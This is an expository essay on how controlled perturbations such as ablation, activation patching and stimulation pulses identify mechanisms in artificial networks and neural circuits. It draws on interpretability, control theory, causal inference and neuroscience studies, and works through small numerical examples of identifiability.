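# What controlled perturbations reveal about the hidden structure of neural networks

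## Observing a network and perturbing it

An artificial neural network is a function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. The activation of a unit or layer is what it computes for a given input. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights and record all its activations, but will usually still have little idea how it works, because a large language model has billions of weights and training does not label them.

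Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how neural networks produce their outputs. In observational analysis, researchers run a network on many inputs, record what happens and look for patterns, without changing anything. In a perturbation, or intervention, they deliberately change an input, an activation, a weight or the training data and measure the response. Networks are unusually well suited to perturbation because researchers can measure and set their internal variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, an economy or a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Causal Abstraction*, a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network.

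### What a probe measures

The standard tool of observational analysis is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from recorded activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, gives a made-up but typical example. A researcher runs a language model on texts labeled positive or negative and stores the activation vector *a* of layer 12 for each text. The researcher then fits the weights *w* and the offset *b* in the formula ŷ = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where σ maps *w*·*a* + *b* to a number between 0 and 1. The resulting probe classifies 92% of new texts correctly.

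That result shows that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden unit computes *i* + *j*, another computes *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third computes *k*. The output copies *i* + *j* + *k* and gives the other two units a weight of zero. A probe can recover *i* + *j* and *k* perfectly from those two units, even though deleting both would not change any output.

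A probe can also score well by memorising its labels. Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in which probes could still score well on random labels with no linguistic content. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that early probing work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Later studies tested this by altering the activations. Some found that the model did use the features, while others found that it did not always use them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must confirm by other means such as interventions.

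### Two units that always agree

Suppose networks A and B have the same two hidden units, *h*1 and *h*2, which take equal values on every real input. Network A outputs 2·*h*1, and network B outputs *h*1 + *h*2. When both units are at 3, for example, both networks output 6. No number of recordings on real inputs can distinguish A from B, and any probe on *h*2 performs equally well in both. Fitting the output as *w*1·*h*1 + *w*2·*h*2 doesn't distinguish them either, because the data only determine that *w*1 + *w*2 = 2.

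If an input puts both units at 3 and we set *h*2 to 0 before the network computes its output, A still gives 6, but B gives 3.

Changing the input could not have done this, because every input gives the two units equal values. The test works because it puts the network in the state (*h*1, *h*2) = (3, 0), which no input can produce. The result therefore needs to be interpreted with some care, since training did not shape what a network does in states it never visits.

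This network is small enough that one could read its weights, but it stands in for the usual case, where dozens of later layers produce the output and reading the weights gives no answer that a person can use. If A and B always behave identically on real inputs, knowing which one we have doesn't help predict its behaviour. It does matter to anyone who wants to change the network, because removing *h*2 to save computation would break B but not A.

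A property is identifiable when the available data determine it, either uniquely or up to harmless changes such as relabelling and rescaling the units. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the data cannot distinguish an equivalence class, and they stress that its size depends on what the investigator can do. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that an investigator cannot tell apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet.

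Identifiability also depends on what the investigator assumes. If the output is assumed to be a weighted sum, setting *h*2 to 0 gives 3·*w*1, which determines *w*1 and then *w*2. Without that assumption, the network could also be C, which outputs *h*1 + *h*2 + *h*2·(*h*1 − *h*2). The extra term is zero both on real inputs and at (3, 0), so the ablation that distinguished A from B can't distinguish B from C. A perturbation to (3, 1) can, because B then gives 4 and C gives 6.

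### Kinds of perturbation

Setting *h*2 to 0 is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average or a value from another input. An input change swaps one prompt or image for another, often a near-copy that differs in a single word. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If both units are at 3, copying in an *h*2 of 5 gives an output of 6 in A and 8 in B. Adding a vector moves an activation some distance in a chosen direction. For example, raising *h*2 from 3 to 4 gives 6 in A and 7 in B. Adding random noise to *h*2 alone makes B's output vary but doesn't affect A's. A change of training data adds, removes or reweights examples, and researchers measure how the trained network differs. They can also edit the weights directly.

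These operations differ in how much of the ordinary computation they leave in place. Geiger and colleagues describe a network as a causal model in which each variable has a mechanism, the function that computes it from the others. A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant. After *h*2 := 0, no input has any influence on *h*2. A soft intervention, as *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) defines it, shifts a variable while its original causes go on acting. Adding 1 to *h*2 is soft because *h*2 still depends on the input: inputs that would have set it to 3 and 5 now set it to 4 and 6. Under these definitions, patching and ablation are hard interventions, and adding a vector is a soft one. Geiger and colleagues use "soft" more broadly, letting a soft intervention substitute any function, which makes hard interventions a special case.

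### Excitation

Perturbing a system reveals little unless the perturbation makes the unknown part affect something the investigator measures. Engineers who fit models to machines face the same problem, and *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini et al., 2025) dates its recognition in control theory to the 1970s. Excitation is the degree to which the applied inputs vary enough to make every unknown part of a system affect the measurements.

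Take a system with one internal state *x* and one input *u*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*)

The investigator chooses *u*, records *x*, and wants to find *a* and *b*. If the investigator holds *u* at 1, the state settles where *x* = *a*·*x* + *b*, which gives *x* = *b*/(1 − *a*). This value is 2 when *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, but also when *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, and for infinitely many other pairs. If the record starts after the state has settled, they cannot use it to tell these pairs apart, however long it is.

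A single pulse does much better. If the system starts from rest and *u* is 1 for one step and 0 afterwards, the state takes the values *b*, *a*·*b*, *a*²·*b*, and so on. These are 1, 0.5, 0.25 in one system and 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 in the other. The first value is *b*, and the ratio of each value to the one before it is *a*. If *u* stays at 0 throughout, *b* multiplies zero at every step, so no record can reveal it. The decay from a nonzero starting state would still give *a*, but a system starting from rest would stay at zero and reveal neither.

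Borghesi and colleagues state the general condition with a matrix. Collect the signals that multiply the unknowns into a vector *w*, here (*x*, *u*), and add up the products *w*·*w*ᵀ over a window of time. The signal is persistently exciting if, for some window length, the sum always exceeds a fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix, wherever the window starts. In plain terms, the signal keeps putting some energy into every direction. Once the system has settled, every *w* is (2, 1), and the sum is a multiple of the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), whose determinant is zero. The direction (1, −2) gets no energy. After the pulse in the *a* = 0.5 system, *w* runs through (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the sum has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both directions get some. (A lone pulse dies away, so it passes only over a finite record.)

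The same sum for the two-unit networks gives a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which also has determinant zero. Both examples therefore fail for the same algebraic reason, but they need different remedies. A more varied input is enough for the system with the settled state, whereas no input is enough for the two-unit networks, so the investigator needs a different kind of access to them. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) distinguish, for linear systems in general, what one particular experiment leaves undetermined from what every experiment of the same design would leave undetermined, and they prove theorems about both.

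*High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) points out that an experiment need only excite the uncertain parts of a system. If the investigator already knows that *b* = 1, the settled value of 2 gives *a* = 0.5 without any pulse.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns which things occur together in recorded data. Intervention concerns what happens to one thing if somebody changes another. A counterfactual concerns how a past case would have gone if something had been different. For the two-unit networks, the associational fact is that *h*2 predicts the output perfectly in both A and B. The interventional question is what setting *h*2 to 0 does to outputs in general. The counterfactual question is whether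 a particular run that produced 6 would still have produced 6 with *h*2 set to 0.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels.

Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to interpretability, using the example of refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Calling the layer *the*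 refusal mechanism goes too far, because other routes through the network might do the same job, and the test does not cover new kinds of attack. A counterfactual finding would identify, for one prompt on which an attack succeeded, a change of activation that would have produced a refusal on that run. Extending the finding to other prompts would require further assumptions.

They set a strict standard for counterfactual claims. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation it holds for the Colosseum. Pearl's method answers such a question in three steps: infer the unobserved factors that shaped the actual run, make the change, then compute forward with those factors held fixed. They argue that activation patching performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really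 interventional.

This seems too strict for at least some questions. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling is deterministic, so once the prompt is known there are no unobserved factors left to infer. If the question is about the network's own activations, rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation in layer 5 is therefore the counterfactual run. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their caution is more warranted when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because someone then has to specify which activations represent the concept and what else stays fixed when it changes.

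They also tried to count how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, placed both the method and the wording of each on Pearl's levels, and recorded a gap wherever the wording was at a higher level than the method. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap. Most gaps were of one level, typically a patching result reported as "the circuit" for a behaviour, meaning a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular computation. Gaps of two levels, found in 12.4% of claims, typically involved a probing result described as something the model "encodes".

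The figure is uncertain. A language model did the main annotation, and when seven models classified the same claims, they agreed only moderately on the gaps. The scheme also scored hedged claims at full strength and placed "encodes" at the counterfactual level, though many authors use the word to mean only "is decodable from". The rate drops to 47% if the 12 most conventional phrasings are not counted as gaps. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures wording, not whether the findings are right.

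Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, attribute the problem to unstated assumptions. They argue that measuring what changed after an intervention does not show why the change singles out one mechanism. None of the ten interpretability papers they picked by hand had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some in passing. A larger audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not be expected to contain such a section. Lin and Liu want authors who use activation patching to state that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property in question. They also want authors to test at least one of these assumptions and explain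 how the conclusion changes if it fails.

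## Two memory circuits that recordings cannot tell apart

A researcher could record both units in the two-unit networks A and B, but even the best instruments record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in most cortical circuits. A popular workaround is to train an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed into one another and so carry activity forward in time, until it reproduces the recordings. Researchers then study the artificial network as a stand-in for the real circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tried this on simulated circuits they had built, so they knew how the circuits worked.

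Some memory circuits integrate their input, meaning they add it up over time and hold the running total. There are at least two very different ways to build such a circuit.

### Feedback and relay

Both circuits follow the same equation:

τ·d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *J*·*z* + *b*·*u*

Here *z* lists the activities of the units, *u* is the input, *b* sets how strongly the input reaches each unit, and the matrix *J* holds the weights between units. The term −*z* is a leak that makes an isolated unit's activity fall to 37% of its starting value in a time τ, the unit's time constant. Any memory that lasts much longer than τ has to come from *J*.

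A line attractor uses feedback to cancel the leak. For certain patterns of activity, multiplying by *J* only scales the pattern by a factor λ, an eigenvalue of *J*. Feedback then replaces a fraction λ of what leaks away, so activity along that pattern decays with time constant τ/(1 − λ). The time constant is τ when λ is 0 and 10τ when λ is 0.9. When λ is exactly 1, the activity does not decay.

The smallest example is a pair of units that excite each other with weight 1. If both are at 3, each loses 3 to the leak and receives 3 from its partner, so nothing changes. They would also stay at 4 and 4, and if they start at 4 and 2, they settle at 3 and 3. The resting states form a line, and input moves the network along it. But the weights have to be almost exactly right, since at λ = 0.99 the total leaks away over 100τ and at λ = 1.01 it grows without limit.

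A feedforward chain has no feedback. Each of its *D* units passes its activity to the next. A pulse to the first unit fades there within about τ, but by then it has activated the second unit, which activates the third, and so on. Although activity in each unit is brief, the total activity of the chain stays nearly constant until the pulse passes the last unit after roughly *D* time constants. Multiplying by *J* moves activity one unit along the chain, so nothing remains after *D* multiplications. No pattern can therefore return as a nonzero multiple of itself, and all the eigenvalues are zero.

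Each link in the chain can be a single neuron or a pattern of activity, called a mode, spread over the whole population. With modes, every neuron takes part in every stage, so no single neuron's recording looks like a step in a sequence.

### One diagnosis for both circuits

Qian and colleagues built a 500-unit version of each circuit. The line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the other 499 at 0.2. In the chain, each stage was a random pattern across the population. Every stage also fed the last one directly, which kept the overall activity close to low-dimensional, as in a line attractor. Both circuits could do the integration task. For each circuit, they fitted a latent linear dynamical system to the activity of 5% of the neurons over 50 time constants. This model assumes that a few latent variables (here five) evolve by a linear rule, and that each neuron's activity is a weighted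 sum of them. They also gave the fitting procedure the true input.

The model reproduced both sets of recordings very well, but it fitted a line attractor to both circuits. Qian and colleagues scored each fit with a "line attractor score", the base-2 logarithm of the longest fitted time constant divided by the second longest. They take a score above 1, which means the longest time constant is more than twice the second, to indicate a line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, a ratio of more than 64. The eigenvalues they built into the circuits give correct scores of about 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain.

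A chain of five stages can hold a memory for only about five time constants, so a five-variable model can reproduce a longer memory only if it has an eigenvalue near 1.

A larger model might help, but researchers usually pick the smallest one that captures most of the variance in the data. Qian and colleagues found that this rule would have selected at most two latent variables for their circuits. Recording all 500 neurons didn't help when the model had few latent variables. Delay embeddings, a model-free method that plots each recording against earlier copies of itself, didn't help either.

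The score comes from *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023). Nair, Karigo and colleagues fitted a related model to recordings from the hypothalamus of six mice. One dimension had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds, and activity along it rose as the mice went from sniffing an intruder to mounting it to attacking it. They chose the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance, which had seven or eight dimensions, and took any score above zero to indicate a line attractor. The score is weak evidence for their conclusion, which may well be right, because a chain could also have produced a high score.

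### Why the fit gets symmetric networks right

To find out when the method fails, Qian and colleagues turned to a case they could solve on paper. Independent white noise drives every unit of a linear network with weights *B*. An experimenter records some of the units and fits a smaller network with one unit for each recorded one. For a very long recording, the fitted weights are

*A* = *P B S P*ᵀ (*P S P*ᵀ + γ*I*)⁻¹

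The matrix *P* picks out the recorded units, and *S* is the covariance matrix of the whole network's activity at steady state. The small number γ sets how strongly the fit favours small weights. The formula is an ordinary regression. Its first part measures how the drive to the recorded units varies with their activity, and the second divides by how much that activity varies. If the experimenter records every unit, *P* is the identity matrix, and as γ goes to 0 the formula reduces to *B S S*⁻¹ = *B*. The fit is then exactly right, so any error in the small-γ limit comes from the unrecorded units.

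In a symmetric network, where the weight from any unit to another equals the weight back, the error is mild. The modes of such a network are at right angles and don't drive one another, so each decays at its own rate. If the experimenter records one neuron, the formula gives a weighted average of the true eigenvalues, which can't exceed the largest of them. Each eigenvalue's share of the average is proportional to 1/(1 − λ), because slow modes build up more activity under noise. If the neuron takes part equally in two modes, one with λ = 0.999 counts 800 times as much as one with λ = 0.2. The fit therefore detects a line attractor if there is one and doesn't produce a time constant longer than the network's longest. Qian and colleagues prove that the largest real part of the true eigenvalues is likewise an upper limit in all normal networks, a wider class whose modes are also at right angles.

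Even here, the agreement is only qualitative. With those eigenvalues and 5% of the neurons recorded, their bound guarantees a fitted eigenvalue of only about 0.97, which corresponds to a time constant of 32τ, while the true time constant is 1000τ.

Non-normal networks, such as the chain, have modes that feed one another, and the averaging argument no longer holds.

### A two-unit calculation

A circuit of two units is enough to show the failure. The calculation below is an illustration derived from the formula, not an experiment that Qian and colleagues ran. Unit 1 connects to unit 2 with weight *w*, there are no other connections, and the experimenter records only unit 2. The matrix *B* has rows (0, 0) and (*w*, 0), so both its eigenvalues are 0. We measure time in units of τ and scale the noise so that an isolated unit has variance 1.

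The covariances follow from the steady-state equation (*I* − *B*)*S* + *S*(*I* − *B*)ᵀ = 2*I*. Unit 1 has variance 1, the covariance between the units is *w*/2, and unit 2 has variance 1 + *w*²/2. Since *P* picks out unit 2, *P B S P*ᵀ is *w* times the covariance, or *w*²/2, and *P S P*ᵀ is 1 + *w*²/2. As γ goes to 0, the fitted weight, which is also the fitted eigenvalue, becomes

*A* = (*w*²/2) / (1 + *w*²/2) = *w*²/(*w*² + 2)

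At *w* = 4 this is 8/9, so the fit predicts a memory of 1/(1 − 8/9) = 9 time constants in a network with no feedback.

Under these assumptions, the fitted time constant of a single recorded unit always equals its variance, which is 9 for unit 2. Unit 2 varies more than an isolated unit because unit 1 drives it. The fitted model has no unit 1, so it can produce the larger variance from the same noise only if it decays more slowly.

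If the experimenter applies a pulse to unit 2, the extra activity decays with a time constant of 1, because unit 2 sends nothing to unit 1 and nothing comes back. After three time constants 5% of the pulse is left, where the fit predicts 72%. (Unit 2 is noisy, so the experimenter would have to average over many pulses to see this.)

A symmetric pair can produce the same fit. If the two units excite each other with weight 0.943, the square root of 8/9, unit 2 again has variance 9 and the fitted eigenvalue is 8/9, but this pair does have a slow mode, with a time constant of about 17.5. The table gives the average share of a rise in unit 2 that remains after three time constants, first when the rise happens by itself and then when a pulse causes it.

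| Network | Spontaneous rise | Applied pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 feeds unit 2, weight 4 | 18% | 5% |
| Units excite each other, weight 0.943 | 82% | 42% |
| One-unit model fitted to either | 72% | 72% |

In both pairs, a spontaneous rise in unit 2 lasts longer than one caused by a pulse. When unit 2 rises spontaneously, unit 1 is usually high too and keeps driving it, whereas a pulse raises only unit 2. This is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, with unit 1 as the hidden common cause.

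The first column also shows that the recording contains more information than the fit uses. The regression uses only the change in activity from one moment to the next, which is identical for the two pairs. Over three time constants the pairs differ a great deal, so an experimenter could reject the one-unit model without a pulse by checking it against longer stretches of the same recording. With a long enough recording, a model with one hidden unit could even recover the two zero eigenvalues. The pulse gives the answer more directly and doesn't require guessing how many hidden units to include.

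That guess is much harder in a large network. For a plain chain of 500 units with weights of 1, where only the last unit is recorded, Qian and colleagues' approximation for the variances in a long chain gives a fitted time constant of about 25, even though no weight is large. If the experimenter records a fixed number of units at the end of an ever longer chain, the fitted network approaches a short chain whose first unit never decays. That unit's real input comes from the unrecorded part of the chain, but the fitted network replaces that input with a connection from the unit to itself. In their slides, Qian and colleagues call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a neuron's connection to itself).

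### Other networks and other fitting methods

The ambiguity seen in the chain also arises in low-rank networks, which many neuroscientists use to model the cortex. The weight matrix of a low-rank network is built from a few patterns. Qian and colleagues made non-normal versions whose eigenvalues were all zero. When they recorded 5% of the neurons, a network built from two patterns looked like a line attractor, and one built from three looked like a plane of resting states.

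In a linear network the fit can't produce an eigenvalue above 1, because the activity would grow forever and no longer match the data. This limit doesn't apply if the units saturate, meaning their output levels off as their input rises. Fits to saturating networks produced eigenvalues above 1, along with attractors (resting states and repeating cycles) that the true network did not have. Qian and colleagues tried three other common training methods on such networks, and each got the attractors wrong in some way. They also added 200 hidden units to the fitted network to stand in for the neurons they hadn't recorded, but it still overestimated the eigenvalues.

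These failures show that a close match to the data is poor evidence about mechanism, especially when the modeller also prefers the smallest model that fits. They don't rule out that some other analysis of recordings could succeed.

Qian and colleagues call direct perturbation the obvious test, but they did not try it on their two integrators or say how precisely an experimenter would have to aim. Aim matters even in the two-unit case. If the pulse to unit 2 spills over and raises unit 1 by two ninths as much as unit 2, the response decays exactly as a spontaneous rise does, with 18% left after three time constants, and it reproduces the correlation that the pulse was supposed to break. Aim also matters in a long chain, where a pulse to the last stage fades almost at once, while a pulse to the first is still travelling hundreds of time constants later and could be mistaken for a stable memory.

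Experiments on animals have started. Qian and colleagues report that O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues stimulated primate motor cortex and found that fitted models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the response, while models restricted to low-rank weights captured how quickly the activity recovered. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues have since used perturbations to test the proposed line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024).

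### Switching off the neurons that start a switch

In an artificial network, an experimenter can perturb exactly the units they choose. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, using recurrent networks they had trained to imitate a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random among a few hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities of emitting each symbol. Their simplest model has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state nearly always emits symbol 1, and the other nearly always emits symbol 3. They trained a network of 150 units, which receives fresh noise at every step, until its output sequences had the same statistics as the model's.

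While the network runs, its activity lingers in one region, which Torre and colleagues call a cluster, then moves quickly to another and lingers there. When they turned the noise off and started the network from random states, it always settled at the same point. The network therefore doesn't store the two hidden states as two resting states, though an observer might well conclude from the activity that each cluster surrounds its own. The noise keeps the activity circling through the two slow regions.

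Torre and colleagues then looked for the cause of the switches. Six units, which they named "kick neurons", stood out in the recordings. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. In the cluster where a group's switch starts, the summed input to its units is strongly negative, so the units output zero. The input rises to near zero in a narrow zone at the edge of the cluster and becomes positive as the switch begins. The weights were consistent with these recordings. The units within each group excite one another and inhibit the opposite group, and two larger populations, about 70 units in all, add up the incoming noise and drive the kick neurons.

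The evidence so far was observational, so the kick neurons might just have been responding early to the real cause of the switches. To test this, Torre and colleagues multiplied the kick neurons' activity by 0 or by 2 and compared the results with unmodified runs that started from the same points and received the same noise for 60 steps.

Silencing the kick neurons kept the network's activity trapped in its cluster, and doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network leave the cluster but overshoot the other one. Removing or doubling the noise that the kick neurons received from the larger populations had matching effects. The network kept switching normally after control manipulations of units outside those populations, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of this kind would stop the switching.

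Both runs in a pair receive the same noise, so the comparison is a counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense, which makes it a stronger test than comparing averages. The silencing is also less artificial than the ablation in networks A and B, because a kick neuron already outputs zero before it starts a switch. Doubling is harder to interpret because, as Torre and colleagues note, its effects resemble those of stronger noise. The overshoot by itself is therefore weaker evidence of what the kick neurons normally do.

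The experiment shows that this network needs its six kick neurons to switch states, but not that those neurons could produce the switches without the rest of the circuit. Torre and colleagues report the interventions for the two-state network. They found similar weight patterns in networks trained on longer chains of states and on a fully connected three-state model, which makes the same mechanism likely there but does not test it.

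## Recovering hidden dynamics from stimulated recordings

Torre and colleagues could silence exactly the units they chose, but an electrode in a brain acts on all the tissue around it. The variables that matter may also be patterns spread over many neurons. State-space models treat such variables as latent. Qian and colleagues, for example, fitted five-variable models of this kind to their two memory circuits.

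*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models* (Nejatbakhsh and Wang, 2025) introduces a state space model for recordings made during stimulation and proves that it recovers the latent variables under certain conditions, including that the dynamics are linear. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to nonlinear dynamics, such as those with thresholds, repeating cycles or two resting states.

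### A mask that cuts the past

The model has two equations:

*y*(*t*) ~ *P*( *y*(*t*) | *f*(*x*(*t*)) )

*x*(*t*+1) = *m*(*t*) ⊙ *g*(*x*(*t*)) + *B*·*u*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

In the first equation, the latent variables *x* determine a clean signal *f*(*x*), and the recording *y* is a noisy measurement of it. In the second equation, *g* maps the current state to the next one, *u* lists the stimulation on each channel, and ε is random noise. The matrix *B* sets how strongly each channel drives each latent variable. The fitting procedure learns *B*, so experimenters don't need to know in advance what each electrode stimulates.

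The mask *m* has a 0 for each latent variable that the stimulation is driving and a 1 for each of the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose two latent variables would next move to 0.9·*x*1 and 0.5·*x*2, and a pulse drives the first with strength 2. The mask is then (0, 1), and the next state is 2 plus noise for the first variable and 0.5·*x*2 plus noise for the second. The pulse is a hard intervention because the first variable no longer depends on its past, even though noise keeps it from landing exactly on 2. When the pulse ends, the mask returns to (1, 1) and the system runs freely from its new state.

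### Why a rotation survives passive data

The same two variables show what passive recordings leave open. (The numbers are an illustration of the proof, not an experiment.) Suppose nobody stimulates and the noise has equal variance in every direction. Define two new variables by turning the axes 45 degrees:

*p* = (*x*1 − *x*2)/√2 and *q* = (*x*1 + *x*2)/√2

Substituting these into the original rule gives

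*p*(*t*+1) = 0.7·*p* + 0.2·*q* + noise

*q*(*t*+1) = 0.2·*p* + 0.7·*q* + noise

Turning the axes doesn't change the noise's statistics. If the second model's *f* turns the axes back before computing the signals, both models produce recordings with identical statistics. Yet *x*1 and *x*2 decay independently, while *p* and *q* excite each other. No passive recording, however long, can show which description is right.

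Now a pulse clamps *x*1 near 2. Apart from noise, *p* becomes (2 − 0.5·*x*2)/√2 and *q* becomes (2 + 0.5·*x*2)/√2, where *x*2 is the value before the pulse. Both depend on the past only through *x*2. A model whose latent variables are *p* and *q* cannot reproduce this, because its mask acts only on whole variables. If the mask cuts neither variable, the next state also depends on the old *x*1, which the pulse erased. If it cuts both, the next state doesn't depend on the past. If it cuts just one, that variable wrongly loses its dependence on *x*2. Repeating the calculation for other angles rules out every rotation except multiples of 90 degrees, which swap the variables or flip their signs.

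This argument depends on the clamp. If the pulse only added 2 to *x*1 without erasing its earlier value, the rotated model could add √2 to both *p* and *q* and would fit perfectly again. Additive pulses with unknown targets therefore can't rule out the rotation, no matter how many the experimenter gives.

Tolle and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulated system with two resting states, with pulses ranging from a purely additive push to a full clamp. They scored each fit by its latent accuracy, the correlation between true and predicted latent variables after reordering, rescaling and shifting. Latent accuracy reached 0.98 under a full clamp, declined gradually as the pulses softened and was poor when they were purely additive. Two models without the mask never matched 0.98, even with the pulses that suited them best.

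### The proof in three steps

The general proof compares the true model with a candidate whose recordings have the same statistics, with and without stimulation, and shows how far the candidate's latent variables can differ from the true ones.

The first step removes the measurement noise. Noise blurs the distribution of clean signals, and the proof assumes that two different distributions never blur into the same one. With additive Gaussian noise, blurring multiplies the distribution's Fourier transform by a function that is never zero, so dividing by that function undoes the blur. The assumption also holds for Poisson counts, a standard model of the number of spikes a neuron fires. Tolle and colleagues assume that both models share the same measurement process.

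The second step shows that the candidate's latent variables must be an affine map of the true ones, *M*·*x* + *c*, where *M* is an invertible matrix and *c* is a constant shift. The argument is short for a single latent variable with noise of variance 1, whose current state is *x* and next state is *x*′. The logarithm of the probability density of moving from *x* to *x*′ is −½(*x*′ − *g*(*x*))² plus a constant. Differentiating this once by *x* and once by *x*′ gives the slope of *g* at *x*, which doesn't depend on *x*′.

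If the candidate's variable is some function ψ(*x*), the same operation on the candidate gives, up to a constant factor, the product of the slope of ψ at *x*′, the slope of the candidate's own rule at ψ(*x*), and the slope of ψ at *x*. Changing variables also adds a term that depends only on *x*′, but the differentiation removes it. The two results must agree for every *x*′, so ψ must have the same slope everywhere, which makes it a straight line.

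This step requires Gaussian noise in the dynamics with the same covariance in every state, smooth *f* and *g*, and at least one state from which a small change in any direction would alter the next state. *f* must also be injective, meaning no two latent states give the same clean signal. Nejatbakhsh and Wang had also required *f* to be piecewise linear, but Tolle and colleagues removed that restriction.

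The third step uses the pulses. For each pulse, let *D* be the matrix with the true mask on its diagonal, and *D̂* the same for the candidate. Comparing how the average next state depends on the current one, with and without the pulse, gives

*M*·*D* = *D̂*·*M*

The entry of *M* in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of true variable *j* in candidate variable *i*. The equation forces this weight to be zero whenever a pulse hits exactly one of the two variables. If a pulse hits variables 1 and 2 together, the candidate can't mix them with 3 and 4, but it can still mix 1 with 2. Full identification therefore requires that, for every pair of latent variables, some pulse hits exactly one of them. Tolle and colleagues call this the unordered pairs condition. When it holds, the candidate can differ from the truth only by permutation, scaling and shift, all of which the definition of identifiability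 allows.

The condition can be met with fewer channels than latent variables. For example, two channels can separate four variables if one acts on variables 1 and 2 and the other on variables 1 and 3, because each variable is then affected by a different combination of channels, with variable 4 affected by neither. For a related class of continuous-time models, *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations* (Zweig, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives tight bounds on the number of interventions needed to identify linear systems from steady-state data alone.

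The guarantee does not remove the ambiguity that caused the errors in Qian and colleagues' fits. If an experimenter records only unit 2 of a two-unit circuit, any value of unit 1 is compatible with a given recording, so *f* is not injective and the theorem does not apply. When the theorem does apply, passive recordings already determine the latent variables up to an affine map, because the second step uses no pulses. Such a map cannot change the eigenvalues of a linear system or merge two resting states into one. Unlimited passive data would therefore be enough to distinguish a line attractor from a feedforward chain, and pulses would be needed only to determine which variables drive which.

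Nejatbakhsh and Wang simulated low-rank and feedforward memory circuits and report that their model recovered the connectivity of both from stimulated recordings. Their theorem requires an injective *f*, so this result doesn't extend to circuits with important activity that the recordings miss.

### Three models of a decision

Neuroscientists disagree about how circuits accumulate evidence for a decision. In a point attractor, activity decays to one resting state, so it mostly follows the input. A line attractor holds a running total. A bistable system settles into one of two resting states, one for each choice. Tolle and colleagues simulated all three with two latent variables and ten recorded signals. They used 40 trials of 20 seconds each, with pulses of random size arriving at random times on two channels.

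A linear interventional model recovered the point attractor and the line attractor but merged the two resting states of the bistable system into one. The nonlinear model, in which *g* is a small neural network, recovered all three systems. The pulses were also necessary, because a nonlinear model trained without them failed to capture the transitions between two resting states. Unlimited passive data would contain those transitions, but a short recording may contain few or none. The pulses therefore both break the rotation and take the system to states that it would seldom visit by itself.

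The conditions were favourable, with noise-free measurements, pulses that were full clamps, and models that had the correct number of latent variables. The recovered flow fields also come from the best of ten training runs, which Tolle and colleagues picked by comparison with the true system. An experimenter could not make that comparison. But the nonlinear model's advantage on the bistable system doesn't depend on that choice, since its latent accuracy was significantly higher across all ten runs.

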